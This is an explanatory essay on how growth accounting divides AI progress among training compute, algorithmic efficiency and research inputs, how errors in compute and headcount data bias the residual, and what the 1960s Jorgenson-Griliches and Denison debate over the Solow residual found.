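# How measurement error in compute and headcount biases the attribution of AI progress

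## How AI progress is divided between compute, research effort and a residual

Growth accounting divides the growth of an output among the inputs that produced it. Economists measure how fast each input grew, calculate how much of the output growth the inputs explain, and call the rest the residual. For a national economy, the output is goods and services, and the inputs are labour and capital. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now apply this method to AI models. The output is capability, measured by performance on tests, and the inputs are computing power and research staff. They credit the residual to better algorithms or, more recently, to AI systems that help with the research. Because the residual is calculated by subtraction, an error in measuring any input changes it too, and the inputs to AI are hard to measure.

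### Solow's subtraction

The economist Robert Solow gave the method its standard form in 1957. He wrote output as Q = A × F(K, L). K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, F is the rule that turns them into output, and A is a multiplier that rises when the same machines and workers produce more than before. From this he derived:

growth of A = growth of Q − (capital's share × growth of K) − (labour's share × growth of L)

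The shares are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the idea, reproduces official figures for American private business from 1948 to 1996: output grew 3.4% a year, capital 3.7% and labour 1.4%. With capital's share at about 0.35, the value that reproduces the official result, the sum is:

3.4 − (0.35 × 3.7) − (0.65 × 1.4) = 3.4 − 1.3 − 0.9 = 1.2

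The inputs account for 2.2 points of yearly growth, and the other 1.2 points are the residual, which economists also call total factor productivity growth.

The sum uses income shares in place of elasticities, which nobody can observe directly. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and the other stays fixed. Solow assumed that each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Under that assumption, an input's share of income equals its elasticity, so economists don't have to estimate the whole function F. But as Hulten points out, this method uses prices to measure what inputs contribute, and prices measure this badly when firms have market power.

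The residual also contains much more than technology. Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956, and Hulten's list includes technical and organisational innovation, measurement error, omitted inputs and a wrongly specified model.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied Solow's formula to AI almost unchanged. They measured capital as the stock of computing power in the United States and labour as the number of people in computing occupations. They based the weights on how much research organisations pay their staff, which gave compute a share of 0.20, compared with roughly 0.45 for capital in the whole economy. This small weight explains why AI papers and patents double only about every ten years while computing power doubles about every two, since a two-year doubling with a weight of one fifth gives a ten-year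 doubling.

Scores on machine-learning benchmarks, however, doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that their data undercount compute. They assumed that AI took a constant fraction of all computing, but the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If they are right, some of the progress they left unexplained came from compute.

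### Log points

AI inputs grow too fast for percentages to be convenient, so the literature measures growth in log points, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity. A quantity that doubles in a year grows by 0.69 log points, one that triples by 1.10, one that quadruples by 1.39, and one that rises tenfold by 2.30. Log points are useful because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. At a few per cent a year, log points and percentages are nearly equal, so the American example works without the conversion. Below, g(X) is the growth of X in log points.

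### First layer: from compute to capability

AI companies use compute both for the training run that produces a model and for experiments that teach their researchers how to train the next one. A single Solow equation blurs these two contributions to AI progress, so recent work uses two layers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, gives the clearest statement of this approach. Its lead author works at METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

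In the first layer, capability depends on training compute (T), the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a model's final training run, and on algorithmic efficiency (A). Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the compute, A has tripled. The product A × T is effective compute, and it gives the first residual:

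g(A) = g(A × T) − g(T)

Algorithmic progress is thus the growth of capability, expressed in compute, minus the growth of training compute.

Nobody observes effective compute, so analysts infer it from test scores. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and find that it rises by about 6.5 points for each log point of training compute. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the company's earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dividing 16 by 6.5 gives 2.5 log points, or roughly twelve times the effective compute. If training the newer model used four times as much compute, algorithms improved threefold, but if it used eight times as much, they improved only 1.5-fold. The test scores are consistent with either case, and outside estimates of training compute have been uncertain for every model since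 2024.

Another approach avoids the conversion by holding capability fixed and measuring how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, shows in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that changing the performance threshold can change the estimated halving time of the required compute by a factor of ten. The direction of comparison may also matter, because the extra compute that 2020 algorithms need to match 2024 results need not equal the compute that 2024 algorithms save in matching 2020 results.

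"Algorithmic" is also an imprecise label for A. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho argues that much of the gain may come from better training data. Some of the gain comes from training small models on the output of large ones, and in such cases analysts usually count only the small model's compute.

Multiplying A by T assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every scale. Ho reports experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that contradict this. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress is then a result of larger training runs, and there is no single right way to divide progress between A and T. But the evidence comes from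 small runs, and Ho calls extending it to frontier scale a heroic extrapolation.

The simple product is still the working model in most published estimates, and one round-number example of it is enough for most purposes. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so that effective compute grows 12x. In log points:

1.386 + 1.099 = 2.485

Compute accounts for 56% of the growth and algorithms for 44%. The 3x for algorithms is the central estimate that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. The 4x for compute is the low end of the 4x to 5x a year that Robi Rahman and David Owen of Epoch AI found for notable models since 2010. The example does not describe a particular company or year.

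### Second layer: from research to algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency has inputs of its own. Cunningham and colleagues combine them into research effort (R), which has three parts: research labour (L), research compute (E) that a laboratory spends on experiments, and research inference compute (K), the computing power that runs AI systems doing research work inside the laboratory. They write:

g(R) = S(L) × g(L) + S(E) × g(E) + S(K) × g(K)

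Each S is a cost share, the fraction of the research budget spent on that input. By Solow's reasoning, a laboratory that wants the most progress for its money will shift spending between researchers and chips until another dollar buys the same progress from either. At that point, an input's cost share equals its elasticity. AI laboratories are young and growing fast, so they may not have reached that point. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares still show what the laboratories believe each input is worth.

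Suppose that in the running example salaries are a third of the research budget, close to what Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 for the cost of training models, and leave K aside for now. If staff doubles in a year and research compute triples, research effort grows by (0.33 × 0.69) + (0.67 × 1.10) = 0.96 log points, or about 2.6x. Algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.10 log points. The ratio of the two, 1.14, is the return to research, meaning the algorithmic progress that each unit of growth in effort yields. If staff had tripled, the return would be exactly 1, which is the value Cunningham and colleagues adopt after setting every growth rate to 3x. Using this ratio as the return also requires algorithmic progress to be steady, since a sudden change in pace would mix past effort with present results.

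The second residual appears when an analyst treats the return to research effort as known. Suppose earlier data put that return at 1. In the year when staff doubled, effort then explains 0.96 of the 1.10 log points of growth in algorithmic efficiency. The other 0.14 is a gain of about 14% that people and experiments can't account for. AI assistance is the obvious candidate, but undercounting researchers could produce the same gap, and the assumed return comes from equally unreliable data.

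Strictly, AI assistance should be counted as an input, through K. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on it, and they left it out of their calculation because they judged that its share is probably still small, though it may not stay small. They also cite OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Whatever AI assistance has contributed is currently counted in the residual.

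### The published estimates

No laboratory publishes full yearly series for these inputs. OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory (a company building the most capable models) to have disclosed its computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it did so in gigawatts of electrical power. Outside researchers estimate most other numbers from financial filings, executives' remarks and press reports. The table gives the ones that recur most often. Two rows count chips, one covering the world's total AI computing capacity and the other the computing power of the chips sold each quarter.

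| Quantity | Growth per year | Log points | Who estimated it, and for when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4x–5x | 1.39–1.61 | Rahman and Owen, since 2010, cited by Cunningham and colleagues |
| Algorithmic efficiency, pre-training only | 3x (95% interval 1.5x–64x) | 1.10 | Ho and colleagues, published 2024, listed by Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all training | about 10x (80% interval 2x–50x) | 2.30 | Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 |
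| Total staff at frontier laboratories | 2x–3x | 0.69–1.10 | Epoch AI, 2023–2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues |
| World AI chip capacity | 3.3x | 1.19 | Epoch AI, published 2026, cited by Cunningham and colleagues |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5x | 0.92 | Epoch AI, since 2024 |

The widest disagreement concerns algorithms. If training compute grows 4x a year, an efficiency gain of 3x a year gives algorithms 44% of the growth in effective compute, and a gain of 10x gives them 62%. Some of the gap arises because the 3x covers only pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large body of text. The 10x also covers post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions and reason at length, and public data on the compute used there are too thin to fit a trend. But estimates that mostly reflect pre-training also differ. Ho's list for Epoch AI includes several, with central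 figures from 3x to 20x a year. One 2025 paper, co-written by Ho, gives 6x by its main method and 20x by another. Ho also accepts that his 2024 paper wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, has argued that this could make the true rate as much as nine times slower. Ho describes the 10x as a best guess that might change from one day to the next.

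The chip figures have changed over time. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) summarizes the estimate of 3.3x annual growth, which covers the period since 2022 and has a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Epoch AI's later count of quarterly sales shows growth of roughly 6x in 2023 and 2.5x a year since. Cunningham and colleagues use the 3.3x figure for the growth of research compute, which is questionable because a single laboratory's compute can grow at a very different rate from the world total. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the same fleet, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, quadrupled each year. OpenAI's compute therefore grew by either 1.10 or 1.39 log points a year over those two years, depending on the unit.

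Staff numbers are less reliable than they look. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an online analysis, gives staff growth of 2x a year at OpenAI and 2.4x at Anthropic, but 1.7x and 3x when it uses Epoch AI's data alone. Epoch AI collects those data from public reports and warns in *AI companies* that "individual data points should not be considered completely reliable". All of these counts also cover employees in general, while the formula needs the number of researchers.

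The data on cost shares are the poorest. Cunningham and colleagues found no series for total research spending and almost nothing on how laboratories divide it. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

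## Which errors cancel out and which end up in the residual

*The Explanation of Productivity Change* (Jorgenson and Griliches, 1967) sets out how measurement errors affect the residual in national accounts. If statisticians overstate labour growth, their estimate of productivity growth is too low by the size of the error multiplied by labour's share of costs. If they understate labour growth, the estimate is too high by the same rule. Overstating output growth also makes the estimate too high.

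The rule also applies to AI, but compute enters the accounting twice, as training compute in the first layer and research compute in the second, with a different weight in each.

### Mistakes in training compute

Training compute has a weight of one, so a mistake in its growth rate passes into algorithmic progress in full, with the sign reversed. In the running example, effective compute grows 12x a year and training compute 4x, which leaves 3x for algorithms. Suppose training compute really grew 5x. The models' test scores haven't changed, so effective compute still grew 12x, and algorithms improved by only 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4x. In log points:

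2.485 − 1.609 = 0.876

The gap between 4x and 5x is 0.223 log points, and estimated algorithmic progress falls by that much. This lowers algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute from 44% to 35%.

Both rates are plausible. Epoch AI estimates growth for frontier language models at roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives about 5x for the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, shows that the rate depends on which models an analyst counts. The last column below shows the same 12x divided by each rate.

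| Models counted | Training compute per year | Algorithmic progress left over |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest of any kind, since 2018, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 3.3x | 3.6x |
| The same, without those two | 4.2x | 2.9x |
| Ten largest language models, since mid-2020 | 5.0x | 2.4x |
| All notable language models, since 2017 | 9.5x | 1.3x |

The 9.5x in the bottom row is for language models, which Epoch AI suggests started small and then caught up with the largest AI systems, so it is the wrong figure to compare with capability growth at the frontier. The top two rows are more troubling because they differ only in whether the analyst includes two game-playing systems.

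Errors in compute figures also bias estimates that hold capability fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts models into narrow bands of capability, takes the first model in each band that has a known compute figure, and looks for later models in the same band that needed less compute. If the later model's compute figure is half the true one, the measured efficiency gain is twice the true one.

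Converting capability into effective compute can also introduce errors. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. They divide the horizon's growth by about 0.45, their estimate of the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in training compute, and then subtract compute growth. This gives algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x. They estimated the divisor from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and advise caution in applying it to others. In the running example, a divisor 10% too small would raise the growth of effective compute from 2.485 to 2.76 log points and algorithmic progress from 3x to nearly 4x.

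The subtraction also attributes to algorithms any gains in test scores from inputs it leaves out, such as better training data. Another omitted input is the compute used when a model answers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes can improve the model's output.

The weight of one on compute growth is also uncertain, because some innovations, such as the Transformer, help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size against training data as another example, and offers extrapolated evidence that these two could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. If each log point of training compute adds 1.2 log points of effective compute, the running example leaves 2.3x for algorithms instead of 3x, and any error in log compute growth is multiplied by 1.2 in the residual. Cunningham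 and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability rises with the square of training compute until compute catches up with the algorithms. The running example can't be that extreme, because squaring its 4x compute growth gives 16x, which exceeds the 12x total.

### Mistakes in research inputs

A mistake in a research input reaches the second residual in proportion to the input's cost share. In the earlier example, research staff doubled, research compute tripled, and salaries made up a third of the research budget, so research effort grew by 0.96 log points. Suppose the analyst can't see research staff and uses total headcount, which tripled because the company was also hiring salespeople and lawyers. The sum becomes:

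(0.33 × 1.10) + (0.67 × 1.10) = 1.10

Headcount overstated the growth of labour by 0.41 log points, and so overstated the growth of research effort by a third of that, 0.14. This lowers the estimated return to research from 1.14 to 1.00. An analyst who already believed that the return was 1 would conclude that effort explained all of the year's algorithmic progress, and would miss a real gain of about 14% in research productivity. The same 0.41 mismeasurement of training compute would have caused an error three times as large.

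Cunningham and colleagues use the return to research to calculate how much each extra ECI point must raise research productivity before AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or compute. The threshold is about 15% with a return of 1 and about 13.5% with a return of 1.14. They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, using a survey figure they think is too high. The headcount mistake is too small to change their conclusion that AI has not reached the threshold.

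Cost shares can be wrong as well. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour a weight of 0.67 at OpenAI, based on earlier work by Ho and Whitfill. That is twice the one-third share in the example. With the larger weight, research effort grows by 0.83 log points instead of 0.96, and the return rises to 1.33. The weights matter here only because staff and research compute grew at different rates. If both had tripled, research effort would have grown by 1.10 log points with any pair of weights that sum to one. Cunningham and colleagues set every growth rate to 3x, so they could calculate a return without knowing the shares, but the result depends on the rates being equal.

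A similar cancellation lets Whitfill and colleagues use a laboratory's total R&D compute in place of separate series for training and experiments. They show that the resulting error is proportional to the gap between the two growth rates, so it vanishes if both grow equally fast. If training instead takes a tenth of the total and grows 4x while research compute grows 3x, the shortcut understates the growth of effective compute by 0.23 log points out of 2.43, using the return of 0.95 that they cite for OpenAI.

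Analysts who work from spending also need to adjust for prices. Suppose a laboratory doubles its spending on research compute while the price of compute falls by a third. Each dollar now buys 1.5 times as much, so research compute triples. An analyst who ignores the fall in price would understate research effort by 0.27 log points and attribute that amount to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and researchers don't.

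Leaving out an input, as the example does with research inference compute, causes little error if its share is small and it grows at about the same rate as the others. But OpenAI reported that inference's share rose 100-fold in six months, which means it grew far faster than the other inputs. If inference averaged just 2% of the research budget, omitting it would understate the growth of research effort over those six months by about 0.09 log points, compared with the 0.48 that the other inputs would have contributed.

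One error can also enter the accounts in two places. Jorgenson and Griliches analyze errors in the price of investment goods, such as machines. A new machine counts as output when a firm makes it and as capital afterwards, so the error moves output and input in the same direction and partly cancels. If investment and the price error both grow at constant rates, the remaining error is the growth of the price error multiplied by the difference between capital's share of input and investment's share of output.

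AI accounting has no such offset, because compute is only an input. If an analyst records 4x growth in training compute when the true figure is 5x, and understates research compute by the same proportion, the estimate of algorithmic progress is 0.22 log points too high and the estimate of research effort is 0.15 too low. Both errors inflate estimated research productivity, by 0.37 in total, so the gain of 0.14 in the example would actually be a loss of 0.24.

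### Levels, growth rates and acceleration

Records of compute are often wrong by some multiple, and whether this matters depends on how the multiple changes over time. Let m be the recorded figure divided by the true one. Then:

g(recorded T) = g(T) + g(m)

If m never changes, g(m) is zero, and the growth rate is correct even though every figure in the series is wrong. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's compute from its spending by guessing which chips it used, what they cost and how much of the time the chips were busy. If they overestimated how busy the chips were by a third every year, their growth rate would be unaffected. The error would matter only when comparing OpenAI's level of compute with another company's.

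If m changes at a steady rate, measured growth is wrong by the same amount every year, but measured acceleration is correct. For example, if compute grows 5x a year but is recorded as growing 4x, algorithms appear to improve 3x a year instead of 2.4x. An analyst would credit algorithms with too much progress but would correctly conclude that their pace was constant. If the analyst estimated the return to research from the same data, the result would be 1.14 instead of 0.91, and in later years this error would offset the error in algorithmic growth. The accounts would therefore show no false gain in research productivity, and if AI systems then began to speed up research, the accounts would show the improvement at its true size in log points.

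A constant error in headcount growth cancels out between periods only if the weights stay fixed. Suppose headcount overstates the growth of research staff by 0.41 log points every year, while labour's share of the budget falls from a third to a fifth. The error in the growth of research effort then shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08 log points a year, so annual growth in research productivity appears to rise by about 0.05 log points.

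If the fraction of true compute that the records capture changes at an uneven rate, the records show an acceleration that never happened. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year throughout. The records are correct for two years, fall to half the true compute over the next two, and stay at half after that.

| Year | True training compute | Recorded | Measured algorithmic progress that year |
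|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3x |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 3x |
| 3 | 64 | 45 | 4.2x |
| 4 | 256 | 128 | 4.2x |
| 5 | 1,024 | 512 | 3x |

Over years 3 and 4, effective compute grows 144x and recorded training compute grows 8x. That leaves 18x for algorithms, or about 4.2x a year. If research effort kept growing by 0.96 log points a year with a return of 1, the unexplained gain in research productivity would rise from 14% to about 62% a year. An observer might well conclude that AI systems had started to do useful research.

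When the error stops growing in year 5, the false acceleration turns into a false slowdown. If the laboratory published its true figures that year, recorded compute would rise from 128 to 1,024, and algorithmic progress would appear to fall to 1.5x. If records instead drifted too high, overstating compute by a factor of two at the end of two years, measured progress would fall to 2.1x a year, which could hide a real acceleration. This kind of drift can arise when laboratories move compute from final training runs to experiments, or when they hire sales staff faster than researchers.

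A factor of two is a small error for these data. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels a compute figure "Confident" if it is accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 30. The error in yearly growth is the logarithm of the change in m divided by the number of years, so if m changes by a factor of two, the error is 0.35 log points a year over two years but only 0.07 over ten. If an analyst compares two "Confident" models released two years apart, and the first figure is three times too high and the second three times too low, compute growth is understated by a factor of 3 a year. Algorithms that improved 3x a year then appear to have improved 9x a year. If the errors are reversed, the algorithms appear not to have improved at all.

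Trends fitted to many models are safer because, as Hulten notes, random errors may cancel, although systematic errors remain. But estimating acceleration depends on recent years, which leaves few models to average. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute for notable models had grown 4.4x a year since February 2022, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x, and could not rule out that compute growth had sped up.

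Economists faced the same question when American productivity growth slowed after 2004. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) found little evidence that the slowdown arose because official statistics were missing more and more of the gains from information technology. Statisticians had already been mismeasuring computer hardware before the slowdown. The errors got worse for some equipment, but the United States was also making less of it, so they affected measured productivity more between 1995 and 2004 than afterwards. Correcting the errors made the slowdown in output per hour worse and had less effect on total factor productivity.

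### The direction of each error

In the table, a plus sign means that the measured residual is too high, and a minus sign means that it is too low. e is the size of the error in yearly growth, in log points, and S is the input's share of the research budget. The last column assumes a known return to research of 1. With any other return, the entries for research inputs scale in proportion to it.

| Mistake | Algorithmic residual | Research-productivity residual |
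|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute overstated | − e | − e |
| Growth of training compute understated | + e | + e |
| Training compute given too small a weight | + (weight error × compute growth) | + (weight error × compute growth) |
| Growing input to capability omitted, such as data | + | + |
| Growth of a research input overstated | 0 | − (S × e) |
| Growth of a research input understated | 0 | + (S × e) |
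| Research input omitted, with the other weights scaled up to one | 0 | + if it grew faster than the others, − if slower |
| Labour given too large a weight, and research compute too small a one | 0 | + if staff grew more slowly than research compute, − if faster |

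## What economists found when they corrected the inputs behind the Solow residual

In their 1967 paper, Jorgenson and Griliches argued that errors in how American statistics measured inputs explained nearly all of postwar US productivity growth. They predicted that the residual would be negligible if statisticians measured output and inputs accurately. To test this, they took data on the private economy from 1945 to 1965, corrected the errors one after another, and recalculated the residual each time.

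### From 1.60% to 0.10%

Their starting estimate deliberately used simple measures, with labour as the number of people at work and capital as the total value of land, buildings, equipment and inventories at constant prices. Each row of the table includes the corrections in the rows above it.

| Correction | Output growth per year | Residual per year | Change in residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49% | 1.60% | |
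| Aggregation | 3.39% | 1.49% | −0.11 |
| Prices of investment goods | 3.59% | 1.41% | −0.08 |
| Utilisation of labour and capital | 3.59% | 0.96% | −0.45 |
| Capital services | 3.59% | 0.58% | −0.38 |
| Labour quality | 3.59% | 0.10% | −0.48 |

The aggregation error came from adding up quantities at the prices of a single year. Jorgenson and Griliches instead used a Divisia index, which averages the growth rates of the different items, weighting each by its current share of total value.

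The price correction changed the indexes that statisticians use to turn spending on buildings and machines into quantities. For most buildings, the index followed the cost of wages and materials instead of the price of the finished building, so it missed gains in builders' efficiency and rose too fast. The official index for new construction rose 50% between 1947 and 1959, while an index based on the price of finished structures rose 26%. For equipment, Jorgenson and Griliches used the price index for consumer durables such as cars and appliances, which rose 23% over the same years, while the official equipment index rose 58%. Slower price growth raised both measured capital and measured output, and because the two effects partly cancel, the residual barely changed.

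Utilisation is the number of hours that workers and machines are in use, and hardly anyone recorded it for machines. The economist Murray Foss had estimated the running hours of factory equipment from census figures on electricity consumption and the horsepower of installed motors. Jorgenson and Griliches extended his series and applied its trend, about 1.7% a year, to all capital in the economy. This lowered the residual by 0.60 points. The matching correction for labour raised it by 0.15 points, because people were working shorter hours.

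The next correction changed how much each type of capital counts. Weighting assets by their purchase price treats $100 of land and $100 of machinery as equal. What matters for production is the yearly rent that an asset has to earn:

yearly rent = price × (rate of return + rate of wear − rate of price increase)

With a 10% return and stable prices, a machine that loses 15% of its value a year must earn $25 a year on every $100. Land doesn't wear out, so it needs to earn only $10. In the accounts, the stock of equipment was growing quickly and the stock of land wasn't growing, so weighting by rents raised the measured growth of total capital.

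Jorgenson and Griliches corrected labour in the same way, using wages in place of rents. They weighted hours by how much men with different amounts of schooling earned. In 1959, men with four years of college earned about 1.6 times the average, and men with no more than four years of schooling earned about half the average. Because American men were staying in school longer, labour input per hour, weighted this way, rose by 0.6% to 1.2% a year. The data covered only men and accounted for their schooling but not their age or occupation.

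After all five corrections, inputs explained 96.7% of output growth, up from 52.4%. Jorgenson and Griliches did not conclude that knowledge was unimportant. They argued that firms pay for research just as they pay for machines, so its benefits should show up as the return on that spending.

They also held that a quality adjustment explains part of the residual only if it rests on independent evidence, such as wages or rents. If an analyst infers that machines improved because the residual rose, then counting that improvement as capital makes the residual disappear by definition. The same rule applies to adjusting AI researchers for quality, since judging their quality by the progress of their models would be circular.

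The 0.10% residual also depended on the starting year. With 1953 as the start, the same corrections reduced it from 2.12% to 0.72%, which left about a fifth of output growth unexplained.

### Denison's objections

Edward Denison, an economist at the Brookings Institution, had put the residual at 1.37 points a year for 1950 to 1962. In 1969, his *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* traced the gap between the two results line by line. For his years, the fully corrected method gave 0.30 rather than 0.10. Adjusting for differences in definitions, newer data and one difference in classification left a gap of 1.01 points, of which the utilisation of capital and land accounted for 0.58.

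His attack on that figure is mostly arithmetic. Foss's data covered factory machinery driven by electric motors, which made up at most 1.4% of total input in the private economy. If its use grew 1.16% a year, the trend from 1929 to 1962, then total input grew faster by:

0.014 × 1.16 = 0.016 points

With the faster growth rate and broader definition of capital's share that Jorgenson and Griliches preferred, this becomes about 0.03. They reached 0.58 by assuming that intensity of use rose at the same rate for everything else, including office buildings, houses, inventories and farmland. Multiplying the 36.2% weight of all capital and land by 1.60 gives 0.58. Denison called the assumption "truly magnificent in its implausibility" and, in questioning its use for farmland, asked whether the seasons had changed.

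The growth rate was also doubtful. For the years up to 1954, it came from a comparison with 1939, when the Depression had left many factories idle. Foss himself suspected that most of the increase happened during the war and just after it.

Denison's other objection, which better data would not have resolved, was that adjusting capital for utilisation can show an increase in input when the equipment's contribution hasn't changed. Suppose two industries each own $1 million of equipment, which Industry A runs for 120 hours a week and Industry B for 40. If both earn a 10% return, as competition for capital should ensure, each million contributes $100,000 a year regardless of its hours. Moving $500,000 of equipment from B to A raises average running time from 80 hours to 100, so the utilisation adjustment records 25% more capital input. At the original rates of return, however, the equipment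 still contributes $200,000 a year in total.

Whether the gain from running machines longer should move from the residual to the inputs depends on why they ran longer. A firm may have bought more reliable machines at a higher price, which already counts as more capital, or hired more repair staff, which already counts as labour. Or managers may have learned to schedule work better, which is the kind of improvement the residual is meant to capture.

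Denison's two smaller objections concern mistakes that are just as easy to make with AI data. Jorgenson and Griliches had counted sales taxes, property taxes and similar items as earnings of capital, which raised capital's share from 29.2% to 36.2%. Capital was growing faster than labour, so the larger share lowered the residual. They had also assumed that industrial machinery prices moved with those of consumer durables. Denison replied that consumer durables were mostly standardised, mass-produced goods, while much industrial equipment was made in small numbers or to order, so he saw no reason to expect their prices to move together. He accepted the new price index for non-residential construction.

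Denison also agreed about schooling. Using different methods, both sides found that education raised the quality of labour by 0.75% a year. Denison's own estimates therefore already included the correction with the largest effect in the 1967 table. The schooling correction rested on direct evidence about pay and schooling for much of the workforce, while the utilisation correction extrapolated from a small sample to the whole economy.

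In the reconciliation, Denison couldn't break down 0.33 of the 1.01 points. He calculated this remainder by subtraction and labelled it "other differences". Part of it came from the rental weights for capital, where he accepted one element of the correction and rejected another but couldn't measure them separately.

### Where the argument settled

The dispute ran until May 1972, when the government's *Survey of Current Business* published a special issue on it. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (2021), Jorgenson and Griliches revised their study in that issue and attributed a much larger share of growth to productivity. The two sides still disagreed about how to measure capital.

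Griliches, who co-wrote the 1967 paper, summed up the outcome in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (1994). He wrote that measurement errors may well be significant, but that the consensus was that they "could not really explain" the residuals away. Economists had come to see better labour and better capital as major sources of growth, alongside technical change that came from research and from knowledge spreading between firms. Adding research spending as another kind of capital explained some of what remained, but not most of it.

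Hulten finds no consensus on how growth divides between technology and investment, though he notes that some later work supports the 1967 view. He thinks the dispute over the final number obscured the 1967 paper's real contribution, which was to use production theory to guide how the data are constructed. This approach requires separating machines from buildings and graduates from school-leavers before adding them up.

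Separating the sources of growth more finely can also show that much of the residual isn't technical innovation. Hulten cites a 1981 study by Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri of the American electrical machinery industry, where the residual grew 1.99% a year between 1960 and 1980. Prucha and Nadiri attributed 42% of that growth to economies of scale, 21% to the costs of adjusting to new levels of staff and equipment, and 35% to technical innovation, leaving 2% unexplained. Innovation contributed only about 0.7 points a year, so treating the whole residual as technology would have overstated its contribution almost threefold.

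Headcounts of AI researchers have the same weakness as the 1967 starting estimate, because they count a new recruit and a leading scientist equally. Economists could correct for this with census data on pay by level of schooling, but AI laboratories publish nothing comparable.

### Why the residual follows the business cycle

Suppose a factory's orders fall by 10% in a recession. The owner keeps all the staff because hiring and training replacements later would cost more. People work less hard, and the machines stand idle for part of the day. Recorded labour and capital don't change, so the residual falls by 10%, then rises by 11% when orders recover, even though the factory's know-how is the same throughout.

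The 1967 corrections couldn't remove these swings. The utilisation series assumed a steady trend between widely spaced census years, so it captured long-run changes but missed booms and recessions. Jorgenson and Griliches called this the most serious weakness of their study. In their fully corrected series, productivity in 1958, a recession year, was still well below its 1945 level. By Denison's calculation, the same series grew 0.01% a year from 1950 to 1961 and 2.01% a year from 1961 to 1965.

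Denison had tried to remove the effect of demand from his own estimates, which shows how much it can matter.

| Period | Residual before adjustment | Residual after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1955 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| 1955–1962 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| 1950–1962 | 1.37 | 1.41 |

Without Denison's adjustment for demand, productivity growth seems to have halved after 1955. The adjustment shrinks the slowdown from 0.96 to 0.23 percentage points, so about three quarters of the apparent change came from demand. Over the whole twelve years, it makes little difference. The adjustment was Denison's own estimate, which he presented as the best he could do.

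In the 1980s economists argued about what caused the swings in the Solow residual. Finn Kydland, Edward Prescott and other "real business cycle" economists attributed them largely to uneven technological progress, which they thought also caused booms and recessions. Robert Gordon replied that much of the movement came from changes in effort and machine use that the statistics didn't measure. Both accounts predict that the residual rises in a boom, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as electricity use or records of overtime.

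Another explanation, which Robert Hall gave in 1988 and Hulten cites, is that market power makes income shares unreliable weights. If firms charge 25% more than the cost of producing one more unit, and a 1% rise in labour raises output by 0.75%, labour's share of revenue will be only 0.60. When hours rise 4% in a boom and capital stays fixed, output rises 3%, but the accounts attribute only 2.4% to labour. The other 0.6 points go into the residual, even though technology hasn't changed and all hours were recorded.

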